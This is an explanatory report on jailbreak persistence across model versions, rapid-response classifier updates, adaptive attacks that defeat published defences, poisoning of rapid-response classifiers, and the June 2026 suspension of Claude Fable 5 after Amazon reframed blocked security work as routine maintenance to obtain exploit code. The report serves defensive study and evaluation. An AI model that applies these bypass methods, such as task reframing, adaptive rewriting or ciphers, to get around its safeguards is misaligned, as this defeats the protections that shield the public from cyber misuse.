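The table can't show which model was hardest to break because the testers had different levels of access and spent different amounts of effort. Franco also ran more kinds of attack against Fable 5 than against Fable 5.1.

Public claims also leave out most failed attempts. Suppose each person who attacks a new model has a 0.5% chance of breaking it on the first day. With 1,000 people trying, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. With ten people, it is about 5%. A popular model could therefore be jailbroken on its first day while an obscure one with identical safeguards lasts for months. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports competition data consistent with this. Participants planted hostile instructions in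 material that AI agents would read, and for every model, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

A lack of public claims can make a model seem harder to jailbreak than it is. Criminals have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, and hired testers usually report theirs privately, so the first public claim may come long after the first success.

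Other claims count as successes only because nobody checked whether the answer was harmful. Franco had a panel of five AI models from different companies review every answer that the attacking software had marked as a success, and required at least four to agree that it was harmful. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of these answers, depending on the target model and the kind of attack. The revised version of *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* reports a similar problem with the first version, which counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Many of those answers were harmless, so attacks looked two to three times as successful as they were.

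A jailbroken model's answer can also look dangerous but be wrong. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how 28 jailbreaks affected accuracy on five benchmarks. On average, a jailbroken model scored about as well as a normal model one or two capability levels below it. More capable models lost less accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6, when reasoning at length, lost almost none under most of the jailbreaks on four of the five benchmarks. Many older jailbreaks may therefore have been less dangerous than they looked because the answers were poor, but developers can't rely on this with newer models.

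### Measuring whether old jailbreaks last

Persistence is the share of a model's working jailbreak prompts that still work on its next version. If 200 prompts broke the old version and 60 of them also break the new one, persistence is 30%.

Even an unchanged model can have low persistence, because its answers to the same prompt vary. If a tester tries prompts that each work half the time, keeps those that succeed and tries them again, only about half will succeed the second time. Such variation is common. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each jailbreak prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Testers should therefore try each prompt several times and rerun it on the old version for comparison.

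Early studies followed jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. *Do Anything Now* (2023) is named after a prompt that asked ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. The jailbreak prompts collected for the paper averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of ordinary ones, and they often grew longer when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. People may have been extending old prompts to get around new defences, but length doesn't show how many old prompts still worked. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) collected 78 real-world prompts and found that GPT-4 resisted them better than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

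*JailbreakRadar* (2024) came closer to measuring persistence by repeating a set of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. In mid-February, around the time GPT-3.5 moved to a new snapshot, all but one of the attacks on it became less successful. The exception was PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites its prompt in response to the model's refusals. Success rates kept fluctuating slightly afterwards. The researchers suspected further unannounced updates, but ordinary variation between answers might also explain the fluctuations.

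### How much can change by chance?

A prompt can stop working even when the developer hasn't tried to block it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 small models of about one billion weights each. They started with 75 base models, three trained separately on each of 25 collections of data. They then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

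The researchers called a prompt reliable if the model refused it at most 10% of the time. They then checked whether prompts reliable on one model were also reliable on another.

| What differed between the two models | Reliable prompts that were also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|
| Order of the post-training examples | 75.0% |
| Training run of the base model, with the same data | 60.9% |
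| Training run and data | 58.7% |

Just reordering the examples made a quarter of the prompts unreliable, and a new training run on the same data made 39% unreliable. A persistence of 60% after a commercial update therefore doesn't show that the developer fixed the other 40% of jailbreaks, since a similar loss occurred in this experiment without any fix.

Most of the prompts still worked at least some of the time, however. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on a second model, trained separately on the same data. The second model failed to refuse them about 93% as often as the first. A prompt whose success rate falls from 95% to 85% counts as lost under the 90% rule, but an attacker would hardly notice the difference.

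A new training run also often changed which attack worked best. The most successful of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most successful on a model from another run on the same data in only 27% of comparisons. When only the order of the safety examples changed, the figure was 67%. A developer that trains a new base model and retests it only with the attack that worked best on the old one would therefore often miss the new model's greatest weakness.

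The study tested small research models without classifiers around them, and it counted any answer that wasn't a refusal, whether or not it was harmful. Its automated grader also missed many refusals. The percentages may not carry over to commercial systems, but tests of those systems surely need a comparison with chance too.

### Persistence across released versions

In the Gemma study, 33.7% of the attacks developed against Gemma 3 obtained harmful answers from that model, but only 2.4% obtained them from Gemma 4. This means that at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4.

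Fresh searches for attacks succeeded more often than replayed attacks, and they showed that Gemma 4 improved much more on some subjects than on others. The searches' success rate for cybercrime fell from 83.3% on Gemma 3 to 1.9% on Gemma 4. For misinformation, it fell only from 79.6% to 52.8%, although the Gemma 4 figure varied widely between the three searches.

How well old jailbreaks seem to last also depends on how a study defines success, because the same answers can give a high or low rate. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* found that attacks from other generations succeeded on Gemma 4 between 14% and 18% of the time when every answer that wasn't a refusal counted, compared with 1.4% to 2.8% under a stricter definition.

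Other research suggests that jailbreaks last much longer. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found against Grok 2 often worked on Grok 3 and Grok 4.1 with small changes, but it did not measure how often. In a large public competition, attacks designed for one company's model often worked on others, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) takes this as a sign of shared weaknesses. But competitions can exaggerate such transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* notes that its participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another.

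These findings are compatible with the Gemma results, because adapting an attack is a different test from replaying its exact words. An exact prompt may stop working after an update while the idea behind it remains useful.

### Why a failed prompt doesn't prove a fix

A single jailbreak technique can produce many prompts. After an update, a classifier may recognize the old prompt's wording but still miss a new prompt made with the same technique. The old prompt may also fail because of chance differences in training, or because the tester tried it only once and was unlucky.

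A jailbreak technique can remain effective long after its original prompts stop working. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks as programs and ran them against ten models. Twenty of the attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more models, so publishing them had evidently not been enough to get them fixed everywhere.

Using 7,826 harmful requests, Franco found that adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against recent Claude models. Fixed disguises, which apply the same transformation to every request, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An adaptive attack, in which another AI model tried many versions of a prompt and developed the promising ones, succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. It usually needed only one or two rounds of revision. Both models would have scored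 almost perfectly on a regression test made of old disguises.

A technique that has almost stopped working can also become effective again. Franco's persuasion attack, which rewrote each request once without feedback from the target, succeeded on 3.0% of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. When the persuasion and adaptive attacks are combined, Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the easiest to break, with a success rate of 8.2%, compared with 2.7% for Fable 5 and 5.8% for Opus 4.8.

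| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Some of the rise could be due to better attacks rather than to Fable 5.1 being less resistant, because Franco used a newer AI model to write the attacks on it. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to run the newer attacker against Fable 5 as well.

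To check any claim that an update has fixed a jailbreak technique, testers need to write fresh prompts with that technique for both the old and the new version, using the same attacker and the same number of attempts. If the technique still succeeds as often as before, the update has blocked only the old prompts.

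## How does a developer fix a newly published jailbreak?

When a developer learns of a new jailbreak, it needs to block the technique as well as the published prompt, preferably before many people have copied it. Rapid response means finding a new jailbreak after launch and quickly updating the safeguards to block it and its variants. Developers who rely on rapid response accept that some attacks will succeed and try to limit how long each one works.

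### From report to repair

The developer first has to find out that the jailbreak exists. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes several ways to do this for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. It also checks past conversations with classifiers that are too slow or expensive to run while a user waits. Anthropic says the bounty programme also tests this monitoring, which should detect participants who get past the safeguards.

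Engineers then try to reproduce the jailbreak on the live system, ideally running the prompt several times.

Next, developers judge how severe the jailbreak is. Anthropic has noted that the industry has no agreed framework for this. One consideration is how many questions the jailbreak works on. In a public challenge on an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight. Another consideration is how good the answers are. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreak techniques cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Anthropic also considers how widely known the jailbreak is and how much a fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

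A classifier trained on a single jailbreak prompt might learn to recognize only that prompt's wording, so the developer has a language model write many variants. Engineers retrain the classifier on these variants together with harmless requests. Anthropic reported that it could create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but that deploying it sometimes took days. It expected this kind of fix to take 1 to 10 days in many cases, and weeks or months when an attack exposed a fundamental weakness.

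Before deployment, the developer measures false positives and checks that the classifier still blocks older attacks. Finally, testers attack the updated system, which they can do more thoroughly if they know how it works. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its biology safeguards and switched off some protections so that testers could attack the others separately. If testers find another way through, the developer repeats the process.

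### The first benchmark

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced RapidResponseBench, a benchmark for this approach. The paper notes that people had publicly broken many new defences within hours of release, and tests how well a system can recover after seeing only a few successful attacks.

The benchmark uses six published attack techniques. One has an AI model keep rewriting a prompt until it works. The others hide the request inside another task, ask the model to give a warning instead of refusing, fill the prompt with examples of harmful answers, approach the subject gradually over a conversation, or put the request into a cipher. The researchers also made a variant of each technique, for example by changing the cipher, and did not use it to prepare the defences. They used separate sets of 100 harmful tasks for training, testing the original techniques and testing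 the variants.

Peng and colleagues tested defences on GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks the user's input. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to turn one or more successful examples of a jailbreak technique into 1,000 similar prompts aimed at other harmful tasks. They then compared five ways of using these prompts to defend the models.

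| Method | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the input classifier on the attacks and on harmless requests | Best on both original techniques and unseen variants |
| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns to block | Strong on the original techniques, much weaker on unseen variants |
| Embedding | Converts prompts into lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on them | Also lost much of its effect on unseen variants |
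| Guard few-shot | Shows the input classifier the five known attacks most similar to each request | Held up better on unseen variants than regex or embedding |
| Defense prompt | Adds protective text to the user's prompt | Gained little from additional generated attacks |

With a single example of each technique, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the original techniques and 93.6% for the unseen variants. These are relative reductions, so an attack that had succeeded half the time would now succeed 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% as an unseen variant.

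Much of the improvement came from the generated prompts. When the researchers retrained the classifier on copies of the observed jailbreaks alone, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both test sets. With 1,000 generated prompts per technique, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the prompts also helped, but less consistently.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Guard fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, perhaps partly because the researchers had trained the classifier on requests from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations they also used to measure refusals. A more serious limitation is that they prepared the attacks in advance, and nobody studied the updated classifier to look for a way past it.

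### Rapid response in real products

Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from its previous red teaming, which it divided by date. Training on variants of the earlier prompts reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Dividing the prompts by date is more realistic than dividing them at random, because a deployed classifier also faces attacks written after its training. But the people who wrote the later prompts had been attacking the old classifier, so the test doesn't show how they would have responded to the new one.

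*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of rapid response in a commercial product. Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, uses the system it describes to update a classifier with 1.7 billion weights that protects its customers' AI products. The system handles both new jailbreak techniques and harmful subjects that the classifier never learned to recognize.

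A person confirms each failure and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and check the labels. The current classifier judges every sample eight times. The system keeps every sample the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easy ones, and trains a new classifier on these and the data from earlier rounds. The new version can go live only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen no more than five points on any earlier one. F1 falls when the classifier misses attacks or blocks harmless requests.

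Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything by hand. These times don't include the company's release review, which Ming and colleagues say now partly determines how quickly fixes are released. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and Sangfor's staff took over.

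Some of the fixes had to make the classifier flag fewer harmless requests. The original version caught 97.4% of harmful requests that used a new kind of role-play, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. A developer that measured only attack success would have missed the original version's high false-positive rate and concluded that it needed no fix.

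Sangfor's rule allows a drop of up to five points in each round, so protection against an old attack could erode over several updates. This did not happen in the six rounds Ming and colleagues describe. The score for the first new jailbreak technique was 96.7 when the company fixed it and 96.2 five versions later. However, the system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it would not learn from an attack that develops over a long conversation.

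Waiting for a person to confirm each failure takes time, but automatic detection can miss attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. It needed only two update steps to reach its best performance on some template-based attacks. When Ming and colleagues tried the classifier on Sangfor's threats, it never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation because the requests looked ordinary.

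Classifiers need regular updates even if no single jailbreak attracts attention. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector trained on one month of data became less accurate over the next nine months as successful jailbreaks changed.

Some weaknesses require a new design. Further testing of Anthropic's first classifiers found attacks that split up or disguised harmful text so that neither the input nor the output looked dangerous by itself. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have found about four, with roughly a 20% chance of two or fewer. The new design makes sense, but these counts alone are weak evidence that it is harder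 to break.

### Which fix should the developer use?

Retraining a classifier is one of several fixes. The table's entries on retraining the main model and banning accounts are inferences from how those fixes work, because none of the studies above measured them.

| Fix | Speed | Coverage | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a classifier | Hours to train and test, often 1 to 10 days in all | The technique and similar variants, on the subjects the classifier covers | More false positives, sometimes concentrated in one field |
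| Edit the system prompt | Minutes | Mostly known attacks, and only in products that use the prompt | May make the model refuse more of everything |
| Retrain the main model | Probably days to weeks | Every product that uses the new version | May change unrelated behaviour, so most earlier tests need repeating |
| Ban accounts | Minutes, once the developer has identified them | Only those users, who may open new accounts | May lock out honest researchers |
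| Withdraw the model or roll it back | Minutes to about a day | Complete if the model is off; a rollback works only if the older version resists the attack | Everyone loses the model or its improvements |

A developer can combine these fixes. It might ban the accounts exploiting a jailbreak while it retrains the classifier, then include the new attacks in the main model's next training run. Withdrawal is the surest way to stop an attack, but it's hard to justify for a jailbreak that produces only rude jokes.

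### The cost of false positives

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

- harmful requests stopped: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- harmless requests blocked: 0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000

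Only about one in 500 blocked requests is harmful, so if a developer banned every user whose request the filter blocked, almost all of the banned users would be innocent.

The same calculation applies to each update. If a fix raises the share of harmful requests caught from 90% to 99%, it stops nine more a day. If it also raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, it blocks 10,000 more harmless requests a day. This may be worthwhile if the nine harmful requests concern biological weapons, but probably not if they are for insults.

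Anthropic has greatly reduced this problem. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues developed for everyday use refused 0.38% of real traffic, which would be 38,000 requests a day in the example. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested in December 2025 flagged 0.05%, or 5,000. Its first check examines every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a more accurate classifier. This check needs very little extra computation because it uses numbers the main model has already computed. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the check doesn't block anything by itself.

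Developers need large samples to measure these rates. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% takes about 86,000 harmless requests per version, according to the formula used earlier for comparing two versions. Harmless requests are plentiful, however. Cunningham and colleagues measured their flag rate with a shadow deployment, in which a new system processes real traffic without affecting users.

A fix can block noticeably more harmless requests from some users, such as biologists, even if the false-positive rate across all traffic stays low. In Anthropic's test of rapid response, the false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that training on additional harmless biology material would probably help.

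### Can the developer respond in time?

Rapid response doesn't help the victims of an attack that succeeds before the fix. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be enough on its own if a single harmful answer can cause great damage. They expect it to work better when misuse requires long interaction with the model, or when people try a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for dangerous ones.

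Anthropic makes a similar argument about weapons. It assumes that a person with only basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It expects an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, so the person would repeatedly lose access. But an attacker could still have three to six days of access in a 30-day month and save up questions for those days. The assumption that an attacker needs weeks also seems less suitable for hacking, where a jailbroken agent might do serious damage in one long session.

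Anthropic's estimate depends on how often new jailbreaks appear as well as how quickly it fixes them. If public jailbreaks don't overlap, the share of time during which one is available is

availability = average days to fix / average days between new jailbreaks

If repairs take five days on average, new public jailbreaks can appear only once every 25 to 50 days for Anthropic's estimate to hold. If repairs take one day, jailbreaks can appear every five to ten days. Anthropic gave no measured rate of new public jailbreaks to support the estimate.

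Private jailbreaks are a harder problem because the developer can't block a technique it doesn't know about. Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker would find one long before the bounty hunters and hobbyists who are also looking. Someone who bought one on the black market would risk detection. Monitoring past conversations may also catch private jailbreaks, but only if it can recognize attacks that the live classifiers missed.

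Some evidence counts against relying on bounty hunters. No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked fully on all the test questions against a two-stage version of its classifiers. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Those experts evidently told Anthropic, but others with the same skills might not. Anthropic recognizes that its bounty could fail if other buyers pay more, and says it will watch for this.

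An attacker can also corrupt a rapid-response classifier through the reported jailbreaks it learns from, as *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm new threats partly for this reason, but this helps only if that person notices the tampering.

### What happens when attackers adapt?

Attackers can study a new safeguard and change tactics. The main evidence on how well defences survive this is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks chosen and tuned for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

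| Kind of defence | Earlier result | Result with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two defences that add or rearrange instructions in the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% for both |
| A model trained to resist known attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Four separate filters | Not given here, since the tests differed | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |

On a selected group of tasks and defences, an automated search got past the defences 69% of the time, while human participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. Defences that combined several filters also failed, but Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against less skilled attackers.

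These results show that a fix can perform very well against old attacks and still fail against an attacker who targets it. They are weaker evidence of how often commercial safeguards would fail. Most of the 12 defences were designed for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. In the tests of filters, their automated attack also received the filter's confidence score, which a real service doesn't have to reveal. But AISI also used an automated attack to find universal jailbreaks for two stronger commercial systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier.

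Supporters of rapid response can reply that Nasr and colleagues tested defences that stayed the same, whereas a developer would learn from each successful attack and update its defences. Anthropic expects repeated fixes to make its system more robust over time, because training against one kind of jailbreak can improve protection against others. This is plausible, but the experiments with Peng's benchmark and Anthropic's old prompts measured only one round of fixes, and Sangfor's six rounds mostly dealt with unrelated threats.

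A better test would let the same skilled attackers return after every fix and record how many hours they needed to break the system each time. If the time kept rising, the fixes would be making the system harder to break. AISI's repeated testing of GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, but OpenAI published no times that would show a trend.

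## What happened when a reported bypass took Claude Fable 5 offline?

Withdrawing a model is the most drastic response to a jailbreak. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models at once because of a US government order prompted by a jailbreak that the company considered minor.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

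Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to get Fable to do security work that its safeguards normally blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

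The next day the government demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, less than four days after Fable 5's public release.

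### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon has not published its report. The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but cooperated when they presented the task as ordinary software maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work.

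Those scripts may be what alarmed Amazon. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with the company's concerns, who said the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", pieces of code that demonstrate a vulnerability. Defenders use them to understand and repair flaws, but an attacker could build on them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned only that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

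Anthropic mainly argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable's demonstration.

If those tests were sound, they are good evidence that the reported answers were not very dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique, because easy problems can't reveal an ability that weaker models lack. A better test would apply the same technique to code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable found those flaws, attackers would have gained something they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it has not described such a test.

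Anthropic also places the bypass within Fable's "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. This description fits the discovery of simple vulnerabilities but fits the exploit code less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it intends Fable to block.

The government's case depends on what the underlying model can do. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is clearly serious. He would be right if the technique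 unlocked those abilities, but whether it did is disputed.

| Who | Position | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The bypass was a threat to national security | Statements by officials, without technical findings |
| Amazon | Reported the bypass, but won't discuss its talks with officials | Nothing from its report |
| Anthropic | The bypass was minor, and weaker models can do the same | Names of the models it tested and a summary of the results, but no prompts or number of attempts |
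| Moussouris | The model was doing normal defensive work | Her summary of Amazon's report |
| Dozens of other security experts | Fable is not a unique threat | An open letter by people who had not read the report |

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes the letter in which experts acknowledged that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that other models can do this too. The letter is useful evidence of what practitioners think about such models in general. The public record on Amazon's specific findings favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from a reviewer it chose.

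The number of jailbreaks is uncertain. At least five companies besides Amazon called officials, according to Axios. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, says officials had received reports of several other companies jailbreaking Fable. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. CyberScoop also mentions an independent researcher's jailbreak claim. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic rejected this claim, partly because some of the examples had not come from Fable 5.

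The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came with no earlier sign of a national security concern. Administration officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

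The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. If the jailbreak was not the only reason, Fable's withdrawal is a poor guide to how the government would treat a similar jailbreak of another company's model.

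Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, private testers, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reported that none of them found a universal jailbreak. The technique Amazon discovered was narrow, so it doesn't contradict that report. But a government may react to a narrow jailbreak too, and a long search for universal jailbreaks gives little indication of how many narrow ones remain.

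### What did the fix change?

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, but Anthropic has not said when the classifier was ready, so it's unclear how long the fix took.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The company has not published the number of attempts or said whether the tests included new variants and testers who adapted to the classifier's decisions. Without that information, the figure is best read as a regression test result. Even a 1% success rate could let a persistent attacker through, but Anthropic says the resulting answers may not contain enough detail to be useful. Its monitoring might also detect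 someone who kept trying.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI appears to have published no results, so outsiders don't know which attacks it tried or how long it spent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no test results either. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

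Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. The fix therefore made very little difference for the answers in Amazon's report. It would matter more if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, and Anthropic's published comparison doesn't rule that out.

The fix also made Fable less useful. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she pointed out that defenders do such work every day. She expects that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos and will be left with the more restricted model. She also warned that other American developers would now feel pressure to make their safeguards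 oversensitive. Anthropic gave no false-positive rates from before and after the change, so nobody outside the company can weigh the lost usefulness against the benefit.

### Why does blocking one technique reveal so little?

The new classifier targets one technique, in which Amazon's researchers made a restricted task look like routine programming. Someone else might disguise the wording of a request or spread the request over a long conversation. Examples of Amazon's technique would do little to help the classifier recognize either approach.

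Other jailbreaks of Fable 5 may already have existed. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI jailbreaks, found 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The corresponding numbers were 130 for Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. The decline is encouraging, but testing a new model with old jailbreaks tends to make it look safer than testing it with new ones would. Hall considers 11 a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short.

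Suppose those 11 techniques and Amazon's had each worked every time, and the fix then cut the success rate of Amazon's to 1%. A test of Amazon's technique alone would show success falling from 100% to 1%, while a test that weighted all 12 equally would show it falling only to about 92%. An attacker using one of the other 11 would still succeed every time.

No verified bypass of the new cybersecurity classifier appears to have become public since Fable returned. That is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic opened a private channel for reporting bypasses on HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws, and people who use it may never publish their findings. Franco's 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 came from attacks on a broad range of subjects, so they don't establish whether this classifier works.

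### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Software security has one for ordinary vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a counterpart for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes.

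| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Available tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | One vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
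| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, if it becomes more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks, or if a single answer, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, is dangerous enough by itself.

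The floor stops a developer from using its discretion to lower an embarrassing rating at the end. It does less to prevent optimistic scores on the individual axes, which still depend on the developer's judgement of a jailbreak of its own model.

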